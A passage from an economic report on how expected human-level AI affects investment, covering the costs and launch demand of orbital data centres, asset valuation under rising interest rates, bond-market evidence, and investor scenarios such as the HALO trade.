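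On this trend, the price falls only if customers buy many more launches, which they will do only if the price falls. At 100 tonnes each, the forecast's 180 launches a year would carry 18,000 tonnes, six times what the world launches now. SpaceX can get around this problem by filling the early rockets with its own satellites, as it did with Starlink. But Google would have to pay the market price, which could stay well above SpaceX's cost while no comparable rocket exists.

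Forethought instead estimates the cost from Starship's expenses and payload. It assumes that a rocket costs $90 million to build and $5 million per flight in the early years, and that it carries 150 tonnes when fully reusable.

| How SpaceX uses the rocket | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Throws away both stages | $475 |
| Flies each booster 10 times, throws away the upper stage | $228 |
| Flies both stages 10 times | $93 |
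| Flies both stages 25 times | $51 |

These results are sensitive to payload. With V3's 100-tonne payload, ten flights per rocket would give $140 per kilogram, and reaching $100 would take 18 flights.

### Where the threefold cost estimate comes from

Barclays analyst Brendan Lynch estimates in *Ashburn, then Abilene, then space* that data centre capacity costs about three times as much per megawatt in orbit as on Earth, according to news reports in June 2026. *SpaceX IPO Lifts Off* reports that Lynch puts the cost of building 1 GW and running it for five years at about $51 billion in orbit and $16 billion on the ground, with the difference due mainly to the cost of launches. Lynch does not expect orbital data centres to threaten ordinary ones within ten years.

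Lynch's numbers may come from an online calculator built by Andrew McCalip, an engineer at the space startup Varda, in which case the two estimates are not independent. *Crunching the numbers* reports that the calculator gives $15.9 billion for the same gigawatt over the same five years on Earth. An article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation gives the calculator's baseline for orbit as $42.4 billion, almost three times as much.

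The ratio also depends on which costs it includes. The $16 billion figure is far below the IEA's estimate of $40 billion to $50 billion for a gigawatt of the most advanced AI data centres, so it must leave out most or all of the chips. Chips cost about the same wherever they run, so including Forethought's figure of $25.6 billion for them raises the totals to about $77 billion and $42 billion and lowers the ratio from 3.2 to 1.8.

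Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* (2026) uses a similar effect to argue in favour of orbit, since higher spending on chips makes the other costs a smaller share of the total. Excluding computing hardware, a data centre costs about $75 per watt in orbit, more than four times the $17 it costs on the ground. But if a complete data centre on Earth comes to cost $100 per watt, as Nvidia's guidance suggests, the extra $58 would make orbit only about 60% more expensive.

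Other estimates of the ratio remain high. According to a news report copied in *Data Centers In Space Space space*, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates that a gigawatt in orbit would cost $170 billion, including $100 billion for satellites and launch, and finds a ratio of three. Canales compared four independent models and found ratios from about one and a half to more than three.

Forethought's model shows how much the answer depends on future launch costs. Each figure is for 1 GW over five years, including chips.

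| Case | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Earth, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| Earth, with its own solar and gas power | $36.8 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kilogram | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kilogram | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kilogram | $30.3 billion |

The two cheaper orbital cases also assume lighter equipment, yet orbit saves only about 5% at $100 per kilogram and 18% at $50. These savings could easily disappear if the satellites were heavier or less reliable than expected.

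### Heat, broken chips and old hardware

Heat is the most common objection to data centres in space. A radiator gives off heat as infrared light from both sides, in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. At 20°C, a good one emits about 770 watts per square metre of panel, but it also absorbs sunlight and heat from the Earth. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* puts the net figure at 633 watts. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy calculated 522 watts, arguing that Forethought had underestimated the heat from the Earth. One of the report's writers accepted part of the correction but thought the net figure would end up above 633 watts.

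The disagreement makes little difference to the cost. An AI1 satellite producing 120 kilowatts of heat would need about 190 square metres of radiator by Forethought's figure and 230 by the reader's, both a little less than the area of a tennis court. Running the radiator at 60°C would increase the heat it emits by two-thirds.

The radiators' weight is a bigger uncertainty. Those on the International Space Station get rid of about 13 watts per kilogram, or 77 kilograms per kilowatt. Forethought thinks thin carbon-fibre panels could manage about 175 watts per kilogram, or 5.7 kilograms per kilowatt, and perhaps twice that wattage with improvements. Engineers have tested similar materials on the ground, but nobody has flown such radiators at this size. SpaceX already cools 10,000 satellites, which Musk has cited to dismiss the problem. That experience helps, but a first-generation Starlink satellite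 had only about 10 kilowatts of solar power, while AI1 has to get rid of about 120 kilowatts of heat.

Radiation in orbit looks manageable for running AI models. Google's researchers put their Trillium chip in a proton beam and found that its memory began to show irregularities at almost three times the dose it would receive in five years behind shielding. They estimate that radiation would spoil about one answer in 3 million. They are less sure about training, where an unnoticed error could spread through the model.

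Training AI models in orbit is also difficult because thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly. Today's laser links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits a second, while Google's design needs about 10,000. But most of a large AI workforce's electricity goes to running models rather than training them, which limits the effect on launch demand. An AI worker that fits on one satellite needs only a modest connection to its employer.

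Repairs could be more expensive. Using failure data from a large Meta training cluster, Forethought assumes that 9% of chips fail each year. After five years, a satellite would have lost 38% of its computing power while its panels and radiators still worked, so Forethought adds 38% to the cost of everything except the chips. This may be too cautious, since the average loss over the five years is only about 20%, and some failures on Earth need only a restart. But launch vibration and radiation could break chips that would have survived on Earth.

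The physicist Varma argues in *Musk's Space Data Centers Are a Bet That Moore's Law Stays Slow* that the main risk to data centres in space comes from progress in chips rather than from cooling. The owner of a data centre on Earth can install better chips and keep the building and power supply, while a satellite owner also has to launch new panels and radiators. This matters to investors who expect AI hardware to become much more efficient soon, because the same progress that makes AI workers smaller also shortens the useful life of a satellite full of old chips.

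SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip industry, concludes that orbital data centres make sense only if demand for AI far exceeds what every kind of data centre on Earth can supply. It thinks that even then, radiators, solar panels and launches would have to become much cheaper.

### The launch formula

The number of launches follows from three quantities:

launches = power × mass per unit of power ÷ payload per launch

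SpaceX's plan to launch a million tonnes for 100 GW of computing implies 10 kilograms per kilowatt. With 100 tonnes per launch, the figure for Starship V3, 1 GW would take:

1,000,000 kW × 10 kg ÷ 100,000 kg = 100 launches

*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) also assumes 10,000 tonnes per gigawatt and estimates that launching this mass would cost $2 billion if the price falls to $200 per kilogram.

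Running enough AI workers to match all US working hours would take 53 GW if each used one H100, or 0.75 GW if each used 20 watts. Putting those AI workers in orbit would take about 5,300 launches in the first case and 75 in the second.

Both of SpaceX's figures are design goals. The mass is more doubtful, because radiators that Forethought considers realistic would account for more than half of the 10 kilograms per kilowatt, leaving little for solar panels, chips and structure. Other estimates are two to four times as high. The consultancy BCG expects launching 1 GW to cost $30 billion at $1,500 per kilogram, which implies 20 kilograms per kilowatt. Another consultancy, Bain, estimates about 1,000 launches of SpaceX's smaller Falcon 9 rocket per gigawatt, or 23 kilograms per kilowatt if each carries its full capacity of 23 tonnes. *Space AI Infrastructure* (2026) uses 40 kilograms per kilowatt.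 The table converts these figures into launches, assuming 100 tonnes per launch.

| Source of the mass estimate | Mass per kW | Launches for 1 GW | For 53 GW | For 0.75 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 10 kg | 100 | 5,300 | 75 |
| BCG | 20 kg | 200 | 10,600 | 150 |
| Bain | 23 kg | 230 | 12,200 | 170 |
| *Space AI Infrastructure* | 40 kg | 400 | 21,200 | 300 |

Bigger rockets would help. SpaceX says that a later Starship will carry 200 tonnes, which would halve every number in the last three columns.

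Because the satellites last about five years, keeping 53 GW in orbit would take about 1,060 replacement launches a year, based on SpaceX's figures. That is more than three times the worldwide total for 2025. A fifth of the fleet would need replacing each year, compared with a thirtieth for power stations. The accelerator principle therefore implies that if growth stopped, a launch company would lose a smaller share of its orders than a turbine maker, as long as owners still wanted to replace their satellites.

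Permits would limit launches sooner. Canales calculates that US regulators have approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year across three sites. If all of these launches carried only AI satellites, they could add 1.45 GW a year and maintain a fleet of just over 7 GW. If the satellites weighed 40 kilograms per kilowatt, the fleet could not exceed 2 GW. Forethought expects the government to allow more launches if Starship works, because it has already ordered agencies to speed up launch reviews.

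Forethought also worked out two schedules. In the slow one, SpaceX has 18 Starships by 2031, each flying every six days, and launches about 4 GW that year in 1,095 flights. In the fast one, the fleet makes more than 10,000 flights a year and up to 100 GW is in orbit by the end of 2030. Starship's four flights in 2026 are much closer to the slow schedule. Forethought thinks orbital data centres are unlikely to hold a meaningful share of the world's AI computing before 2030 but could take much of the new capacity during the 2030s, assuming AI has not transformed the economy by then.

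### Why launches depend so much on physical scale

Reducing an AI worker's power from 1,400 to 20 watts cuts both the electricity and the launches in the formula by a factor of 70. In practice, launches would probably fall further, because 0.75 GW could be supplied on Earth. As long as running AI workers in orbit costs more than running them on the ground, companies will choose orbit only when they run short of sites or electricity on Earth.

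Launch demand is then what remains after Earth has supplied all it can:

power in orbit = power customers want − power available on Earth

If demand for AI power is below what sites on Earth can supply, nothing goes into orbit. Suppose that these sites can supply 100 GW and customers want 130 GW. The table shows how the number of launches changes as this demand rises or falls, assuming 100 launches per gigawatt in orbit.

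| Change in demand | Power customers want | Used on Earth | Used in orbit | Launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% more | 156 GW | 100 GW | 56 GW | 5,600 |
| None | 130 GW | 100 GW | 30 GW | 3,000 |
| 20% less | 104 GW | 100 GW | 4 GW | 400 |
| 30% less | 91 GW | 91 GW | none | none |

A 20% fall in demand removes 87% of the launches but leaves the power stations on Earth fully used. Power stations also have other customers, such as homes, factories and electric cars, whereas 3,000 Starship launches would carry a hundred times the mass the world launches today.

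The rebound effect can benefit launch companies. If AI workers needed 20% less power, their price also fell by 20%, and the price elasticity were 1.25, customers would want about 137 GW instead of 130 GW, and launches would rise by about a quarter. Rocket investors therefore need to be even more confident about the elasticity than turbine investors.

Data centres in orbit need the same chips and memory as those on the ground, so they don't help while memory is the scarcest part. They could ease shortages of power and grid connections, but those shortages exist now, when Starship has barely started to carry cargo. By the time Starship can launch several gigawatts of data centres a year, turbine makers may have caught up with demand, and developers will have had years to build solar farms and batteries. Orbital data centres will be needed in the 2030s only if demand keeps growing faster than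 suppliers on Earth can respond, or if local opposition and slow permits prevent them from responding.

The rule would change if launches became cheap enough to make computing cost less in orbit than on Earth, as in Forethought's $100 and $50 cases. Companies would then choose orbit even with plenty of power on the ground, and launch demand would be proportional to all new AI computing. SpaceX might also launch satellites at a loss to secure the market before competitors have similar rockets. But lower prices would reduce the revenue from each launch. At $1,500 per kilogram, launching today's 3,000 tonnes would cost about $4.5 billion. At $100, customers would spend that much only if they launched 45,000 tonnes a year, enough for 4.5 GW of new satellites at SpaceX's figure.

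### An economy that outgrows the Earth

A fully automated economy could create demand for launches even if AI workers used very little power. If steelworks, smelters and robot factories kept doubling, they would eventually run out of room on Earth, permission to build or safe ways to get rid of their heat.

Carl Shulman puts the waste-heat limit on energy use at about a million watts per person. For 8 billion people, that is 8,000 terawatts, about 400 times the world's present use of roughly 20 terawatts. Reaching it would take between eight and nine doublings.

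| Time for energy use to double | Time to reach 8,000 terawatts |
|---|---|
| 1 year | about 9 years |
| 4 years | about 35 years |
| 23 years (3% growth) | about 200 years |

The fastest case starts only after machines can do all physical work. Even if that happened in the early 2030s, a rocket factory built in 2027 would probably have worn out or become obsolete before overheating of the planet limited growth. Political limits could apply much sooner, because people may refuse to live among solar farms and smelters. But building in a desert, at sea or in a more permissive country would usually be cheaper than building in orbit.

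The energy used in launches is another reason to build solar power on Earth first. Starship burns about 1,000 tonnes of methane per flight, which contains roughly 14 gigawatt-hours. At 10 kilograms per kilowatt, the satellites on board would supply 10 megawatts and take about two months to generate that much energy. Damon Binder's minimal solar design, if it worked, would generate as much energy as was used to make it in about ten days. An economy trying to double as fast as possible would therefore cover available land with cheap panels before it launched many.

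SpaceX plans for industry beyond the Earth. In its prospectus, it describes Terafab, a project that aims in the long term to make a terawatt of computing hardware a year. Launching all of that hardware from Earth would take 100,000 Starship flights a year, or about 270 a day. SpaceX also intends to build a mass driver on the Moon, which would launch cargo into space using electromagnets instead of rockets.

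A successful lunar industry might need few launches from Earth, because it could make most of its own equipment. Suppose that 100 Starship payloads, carrying 10,000 tonnes of robots and machine tools, reached the Moon, and that the factories there doubled every year using local materials. After ten years they would have about 10 million tonnes of equipment. Starship would have to refuel in orbit to reach the Moon, so delivering the first 10,000 tonnes could take around a thousand flights. Sending all 10 million tonnes from Earth would take about a thousand times as many. Nobody has built even a small factory on the Moon, and chips would be among the last things a lunar factory could make. Even if activity in space became enormous, demand for rockets could therefore be huge or fairly small, depending on how soon factories in space could make their own equipment.

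## Valuing long-lived assets when human-level AI is expected

Investors can use forecasts of turbine orders or rocket launches to estimate how busy an industry will be. To decide what to pay for a power station or a factory, they also need to know what the asset will earn in each year of its life and what that income is worth today.

### Present value

Money now is worth more than the same amount later, because its owner can earn interest in the meantime. At 5% interest, $100 grows to $105 in a year, so a promise of $105 in a year's time is worth $100 today. The present value of an asset adds up all its future income, discounted in this way:

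present value = income in year 1 ÷ (1 + r) + income in year 2 ÷ (1 + r)² + …

If the income is in today's prices, r is the real interest rate (the rate after subtracting inflation), plus a risk premium if the asset is risky.

Human-level AI can change three things in this formula. An asset earns more while such assets are scarce, and it earns less, or nothing, once companies have built cheaper replacements. The interest rate may also rise, which lowers the present value of all later income. The earlier gas plant example left out interest, so it showed only the first two effects.

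Suppose a plant earns 1 unit a year for 30 years.

| What happens | Value today |
|---|---|
| No human-level AI, interest rate of 5% | 15.4 |
| AI triples the plant's income in years 6 to 10 and ends it after that | 14.5 |
| The same, and the interest rate rises to 30% from year 6 | 10.1 |

In the second case the plant earns 20 units over its life instead of 30, but its value falls by only 6% because so much of the income comes early. The rise in interest rates lowers its value far more. To restore the plant's value to 15.4, its income in the scarce years would have to rise 3.3-fold at a 5% interest rate, or 5.8-fold at 30%.

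The plant's value also depends heavily on how long the boom lasts. At a constant 5%, the plant is worth 8.7 if the boom lasts two years and 22.5 if it lasts ten. Income after the boom matters less than people often assume. At 5%, the plant would need to earn only 11% of its original income from year 11 onwards to be worth 15.4. At 30%, even a full recovery to 1 unit a year would add only 0.7 to its value.

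The next table adds a lead time, assuming that the buyer pays the full price today and that the boom still comes in years 6 to 10.

| Lead time | No human-level AI | Boom, 5% interest | Boom, 30% interest from year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 | 14.5 | 10.1 |
| 3 years | 13.3 | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| 5 years | 12.0 | 10.2 | 5.7 |
| 7 years | 10.9 | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| 10 years | 9.4 | 0 | 0 |

A plant with a ten-year lead time opens too late to profit from the scarce years, and by then cheaper replacements have taken its market. A plant that is already running, with only ten years left, would be worth 7.7 without human-level AI, 14.5 with the boom, and 10.1 if interest rates also rise. Existing plants are therefore the better purchase for someone who expects a short boom soon, provided that sellers have not already raised their prices to match.

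### Why interest rates might rise

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, which pushes interest rates up. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, apply this argument to AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. They add that people who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save, so this expectation raises interest rates too.

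The simplest version of the argument is a formula that economists call the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g ÷ ψ

Here ρ measures people's impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, and ψ measures how willing people are to consume less in one year in exchange for more in another. With ρ at 1% and ψ at 1, growth of 1% gives a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives a rate of 31%. The plant example uses a rate of roughly 31%.

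The result depends heavily on ψ, which economists usually set between 0.2 and 2. If ψ is 2, 30% growth would imply an interest rate of only 16%. Chow and colleagues' data suggest a similar rate. Across up to 89 countries, a one-percentage-point rise in expected growth was associated with a rise of about half a point in real interest rates. Extrapolating to 30% growth would add about 15 points to rates, but no country in the data grew nearly that fast, and growth explained only a small part of the changes in rates. If rates rose to 16% from year 6, the example plant would be worth 12.0.

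Companies' demand for money also pushes interest rates up. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin points out that AI companies are already borrowing heavily to build data centres, which probably raises rates. The pressure would be much stronger in an automated economy. At 30% interest, money doubles in 2.6 years. If robots and machines could double their own number faster than that, few people would lend at 5%.

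There are good reasons to doubt the Ramsey rule, some of which Chow and colleagues raise themselves. Interest rates depend on how much people value extra consumption in future, and fast growth might not reduce that by much. New products could keep people wanting more however rich they became, which is one reason the blog post *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not one thing. People may also care mainly about having more than their neighbours. And if AI makes the future very uncertain, they may save more as a precaution.

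*AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) predicts the opposite. In its model, households gain very unequally from AI. Growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. The lower rate may not help the owner of a power plant, because the plant, like shares, is a risky asset, and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. If the owner had to discount income at 20% from year 6, the plant would be worth 11.4, closer to the pessimistic case than to the optimistic one.

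Interest rates could also rise before human-level AI arrives. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that compete to build up wealth before then, because wealthier households will control more of the AI workforce. In the model, one-year rates reach 10% to 16% during this period. At rates of 12% for the first five years and 30% after that, the plant in the example would be worth only 7.8.

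### What bond markets show

Yields on inflation-protected government bonds measure real interest rates directly. In March 2026, Halperin put the US 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but well within the historical range. By August it was around 3% (Robertson 2026, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*). Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had by then issued almost $220 billion of bonds in 2026, twice their total for 2025, and the US government was running a deficit of about 6% of GDP.

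Strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). They think most of that effect comes from hopes of faster productivity growth, and only a quarter of it from AI companies' borrowing. The 10-year real yield was about 2.9% in October, compared with 4% during the dot-com boom.

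These yields are far too low for investors to be confident of explosive growth. If investors were sure that real rates would jump from 2% to 30% five years from now, a 10-year bond would already yield about 15%. But the yields are consistent with a smaller chance of such a jump. Ignoring any risk premium, investors would demand a yield of 2.9% if they saw a 12% chance of the jump and otherwise expected rates to stay at 2%. Worry about the deficit might also lead them to demand 2.9%, even if they gave no thought to AI.

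Changes in yields should be easier to interpret than their level, because researchers can look at the days when news about AI arrives. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which leading developers released major models. Yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks, whereas under the Ramsey rule they should rise on good news about AI. The fall was concentrated around the 17 dates when users of the forecasting site Metaculus moved their predicted arrival dates for general AI earlier, and yields hardly moved around the other 13.

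Taken literally, the standard model implies that each release made investors expect slightly slower growth in consumption, or a slightly smaller chance of extinction or unlimited abundance. Andrews and Farboodi consider several other explanations, such as that the gains from AI may go to wealthy people who save most of their income, but say they can't tell from their data which is right. A follow-up, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), looks separately at models that anyone can download. According to Andrews and Farboodi, it finds that yields rise when developers release these open models and fall when they release closed ones. Open models may spread the gains more widely, which would explain the difference, but it is hard to be sure with so few releases.

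*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Lustig, Kung and Paron, argues that good news about AI lowers the US government's borrowing costs by making its debt safer, because faster growth brings in much more tax revenue but adds little to spending. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year would make the debt worth $1.3 trillion more, and that yields would fall by about 0.7 percentage points if markets fully recognised this. On this view, the news doesn't make a power plant any safer, so its owner should not use the lower rate to value it. However, Andrews and Farboodi found that yields on financially strong companies' bonds also fell, and that the price of insurance against a US government default showed no clear pattern. Government finances are therefore unlikely to be the full explanation for the fall in yields.

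In the forum post that came before their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low long-term interest rates that either transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets are badly wrong about it. An investor who expects human-level AI by 2030 has to believe something like the second, and so should be careful about using today's rates to value an asset that will still be running in 2050.

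Such an investor can gain from the market's mistake by borrowing at a fixed rate. Suppose the owner of the plant borrows 10 units for 30 years at 5% and repays 0.65 units a year. If rates jump to 30% after five years, the present value of the remaining payments drops from 9.2 units to 2.2. This is a loss for the lender and a gain for the owner, and it offsets much of the fall in the plant's value. A company that has to renew its loan every few years lacks this protection, because it would have to refinance at the higher rates.

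### Cheap equipment that wears out quickly

High interest rates also change what competitors build. Damon Binder argues in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* that firms in a fast-growing economy would choose cheap, short-lived equipment. In an economy that doubles every year, output grows more than a billionfold over the life of a 30-year machine. For nearly all of that time, the machine would be a negligible part of the capital stock, so paying extra to make it last would be a waste.

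This example compares two plants that produce the same amount each year. Each plant's yearly cost is the constant annual income that would just repay its purchase price with interest.

| Plant | Price | Life | Yearly cost at 5% | Yearly cost at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durable | 10 | 30 years | 0.65 | 3.0 |
| Cheap | 4 | 5 years | 0.92 | 1.6 |

At a 5% discount rate the durable plant is the better choice, but at 30% the cheap one costs about half as much to own. Competition would then push the price of a year's output down to about 1.6 units. Thirty years of that income, discounted at 30%, is worth 5.5 units, so a brand-new durable plant in perfect working order would sell for little more than half of what it cost to build.

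Binder considers the size of this effect one of the less certain parts of the argument. Making equipment 10% or 20% cheaper would probably shorten its life only a little, but the example uses a 60% saving, and nobody knows how far engineers could cut costs before the equipment became unusable. Binder's minimal solar design is an extreme case of trading lifespan for lower cost.

Cheap labour would also reduce the cost of replacing assets. Binder estimates that robots and computing could do a person's work for roughly 8% of the present wage. If wages account for half the cost of building a plant, including the wages paid by suppliers, a new plant would cost 46% less. Once companies had time to build as many as they wanted, buyers would not pay much more for an old plant than the cost of a new one.

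### What the forecast dates mean

Well-known forecasts differ by about twenty years, partly because they refer to different events. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert answered 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) answered 2047. Both dates assume that AI reaches this level this century.

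The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). This is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, yet the date is much earlier. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives a median date of 2040 for full automation and a 20% chance that AI will improve itself fast enough to surpass every human expert before 2029.

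The table applies these dates to a plant that is running at the end of 2026 and has 30 years left. The assumptions are that a five-year boom begins the year after each milestone and that the plant earns nothing after the boom. Without human-level AI, the plant would be worth 15.4.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Value at 5% | Value if rates rise to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | 2030 | 14.2 | 9.6 |
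| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 | 16.5 | 13.6 |
| Superforecasters | AI beats most professionals at non-physical work | 2047 | 17.5 | 15.4 |
| Experts | AI beats most professionals at non-physical work | 2050 | 17.8 | 16.1 |

If human-level AI arrives when the superforecasters expect, the plant is worth as much as it would be without AI, even if interest rates rise sharply. An investor who agrees with Patel instead might pay 38% less for it.

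None of the milestones marks the start of a boom in power plants. AI that outperforms accountants and lawyers could change little at steelworks and building sites, and even AI with expert ability in every field would need robots to do physical work. Erdil's milestone is probably the closest to the start of a boom. If the boom came five years later than the table assumes, the values based on Patel's date would rise from 14.2 to 15.5 at a constant interest rate, and from 9.6 to 11.8 with rising rates.

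Valuing a plant using a single date also ignores the risk of an early boom. Suppose an investor reads Erdil's figures as a 20% chance of a boom starting in 2029, a 30% chance of one starting around 2035, and a 50% chance of none during the plant's life. With rising interest rates, the plant is worth 8.5, 11.4 and 15.4 in the three cases, or 12.8 on average. Using only the median date of 2040 gives 13.6, which is too high because an early boom would lower the plant's value so much.

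### Assets that competitors can't copy

The prices of turbines, solar panels, robots and buildings can rise a lot during a shortage, but the shortage ends when enough companies have built more. Other assets stay valuable for as long as something prevents people from making more.

| Asset | Why it is scarce | What could end the scarcity |
|---|---|---|
| Land near customers and power lines | Nobody can add land in the same place | Industry moves to deserts, to the sea or abroad |
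| Permits | Governments limit how many they grant | A change in the rules |
| Grid connections | Utilities build them slowly | Customers generate their own power, or robots build lines quickly |
| Mineral rights | Good deposits are rare | Substitutes such as aluminium for copper, or cheaper mining of poor ores |

Permits and grid connections are valuable mostly because rules and delays make them hard to get. They would be worth most in a country where AI creates huge demand for power and the government still restricts construction. If that government wanted the AI boom badly enough, it could vote to lift the restrictions, which would make the permits and connections worthless at once.

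Land seems the safest of the four, but its price is very sensitive to interest rates. If rent grows at a steady rate forever, the value of land is:

value = next year's rent ÷ (interest rate − growth rate of rent)

With an interest rate of 5% and rent growing by 2% a year, land is worth 33 times the rent. Suppose AI raises the interest rate to 31%. If rents grow by 30% a year, as fast as the economy, land is worth 100 times the rent. If they grow by only 20%, it is worth nine times the rent. Rents could not grow this fast forever, but the example shows that an asset can lose most of its value even while its income rises rapidly. Chow and colleagues say that land and commodities "could skyrocket" if AI can replace workers but not these inputs, an assumption they call highly uncertain.

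Many purchases combine the two kinds of asset. A gas plant comes with a site, a permit and a grid connection, and a later owner could replace the turbines with something cheaper. If the site in the first example could be sold for 5 units at the end of year 10, the plant would be worth 17.6 units instead of 14.5, with interest at a constant 5%. If interest were 30% from year 6, the sale would add only 1.1 units. A buyer should therefore ask how much of the price pays for the machinery and how much for the right to use the site.

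### Long contracts

An owner who doesn't want their income to depend on AI can sell the plant's output in advance. Suppose a data-centre company agrees to pay 1 unit a year for 20 years, whatever the market price. At a 5% discount rate, the contract is worth 12.5 to the owner, compared with 14.5 from selling at market prices through the boom. The owner gives up 2 units, but their income no longer depends on when the boom starts or whether it comes. The buyer gets cheap power during the boom, then has to keep paying for ten years after the market price has collapsed.

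The contract moves the price risk to the buyer but leaves the interest-rate risk with the owner. If rates rise to 30% from year 6, twenty years of fixed payments are worth 6.9, less than the 10.1 the plant would earn on the open market. Fixed-rate debt of a similar length would solve this, because the owner would receive and pay fixed amounts over the same period. A contract price that rises with market prices would help too, though the buyer would then benefit less from the boom.

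The contract also protects the owner only if the buyer keeps paying, and buyers have an incentive to look for a way out when the contract costs them more than the market price. If the data-centre company goes bankrupt at the end of year 10, the owner will have sold below the market price throughout the boom and then lost the customer when the price collapsed. In that case the contract is worth 7.7 at 5%, about half of what the owner would have made without one. Who signs the contract therefore matters as much as its length, because a subsidiary set up to run one data centre could fail without its parent company having to pay anything, unless the parent had guaranteed the payments.

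### Losing the property

All these values depend on the owner keeping the asset and its income. Chow and colleagues point out that a government might nationalise a company that developed transformative AI. Power plants and factories may be easier targets, because they can't move abroad. Governments have also limited energy profits in less extreme circumstances. In 2022, when a gas shortage drove up electricity prices, the European Union capped what wind, solar, nuclear and some other power stations could earn at €180 per megawatt-hour.

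This kind of risk is bad for investors because it is greatest in the years when the asset earns most. At a constant 5% discount rate, a tax that took half of the plant's extra income during the boom would reduce its value from 14.5 to 11.1. A 30% chance of losing the plant without compensation at the start of year 6 would reduce it to 11.5. Either would turn a small loss from AI into a large one. Even without a boom, a steady 2% annual chance of losing the plant would do similar damage over a longer period, cutting its value from 15.4 to 12.2.

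Ownership in general might also become less secure. Today governments depend on people's work and taxes, which gives them a reason to protect property and enforce contracts. If AI did most of the work, a government or a few companies that controlled the AI might have less reason to respect the claims of small shareholders. They could take those claims away legally, for example by issuing new shares cheaply to insiders or moving profits to another company. Nobody can reliably estimate how likely this is, but it is probably less likely where courts are independent and owners are numerous enough to have political influence.

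Extinction would make every asset worthless at the same time, so the risk of it gives people a reason to save less, but no reason to prefer software companies to power stations. But the risk of expropriation varies between assets and between countries, so an investor can reduce it by owning several kinds of asset in more than one country.

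## Checking what investors' scenarios assume

Investors rarely write down all five assumptions. Most start with a story about which companies AI will help or hurt, so anyone testing the story has to infer the assumptions. Four stories have been especially influential. Josh Brown (2026), an investment adviser, recommended companies with heavy assets, arguing that AI can't displace them. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted an enormous expansion of computing and electricity in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* (2025), the venture capitalist David Cahn argued that only human-level AI could justify the data centres companies were planning. Citrini and Shah (2026), in *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, imagined AI working so well that it causes an economic collapse.

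The table fills in the five items for each story. Many of the entries are inferences, because the writers did not address every item.

| | HALO trade | Aschenbrenner | Cahn | Citrini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | No date | 2027 | Further away than the builders assume | By 2028, at least for office work |
| Hardware per AI worker | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Small |
| Robots | Not soon | Not needed | Not stated | Not needed |
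| Adoption | Fast in offices, slow in heavy industry | Fast, with fewer limits on building | Too slow to pay for the data centres | Very fast |
| Work left to people | Physical work | Physical work | Most work, for now | Physical work |

### The HALO trade

Brown, who runs Ritholtz Wealth Management, coined the term HALO on February 8, 2026, according to VettaFi's *Strategic Exposure to Heavy Assets and the HALO Trade* (2026). In January and February, software shares fell sharply while the oilfield-services firm Baker Hughes, the tractor maker John Deere and the shipping company FedEx each rose more than 30%. Brown concluded that fund managers were moving into companies that "can't be messed with by Anthropic and Gemini and ChatGPT", as he told Sherwood News in *Investors are piling into “heavy assets, low obsolescence” stocks* (2026). He is a consultant to the fund company Roundhill, which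 now runs a HALO fund, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Demand for Data Center Power Continues to Outpace Expectations* (2026), so he has an interest in the idea's success.

Goldman Sachs turned the idea into a method for choosing stocks. *HALO Stocks in Emerging Markets Could Extend Rally as Heavy Industries Surge* (2026) describes how the bank's analysts scored emerging-market companies on six measures of capital intensity, then compared 80 companies from the heaviest industries with 80 from the lightest. Between late 2025 and June 5, 2026, the heavy group would have returned 115% and the light group 7%.

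Part of that gap is a return on AI hardware. The heavy group includes semiconductor makers, and more than two-thirds of its companies are in China, South Korea and Taiwan. Goldman Sachs attributes the gap mainly to better earnings, since analysts' forecasts of the heavy group's earnings rose 45% in 2026 while forecasts for the light group stayed flat. But if earnings forecasts rose 45% and prices rose 115%, investors were also paying about 48% more for each dollar of expected earnings (2.15 ÷ 1.45 = 1.48). That figure is approximate because the two periods don't match exactly. The higher price per dollar of earnings is the part of the gap that depends most on the assets staying valuable for a long time.

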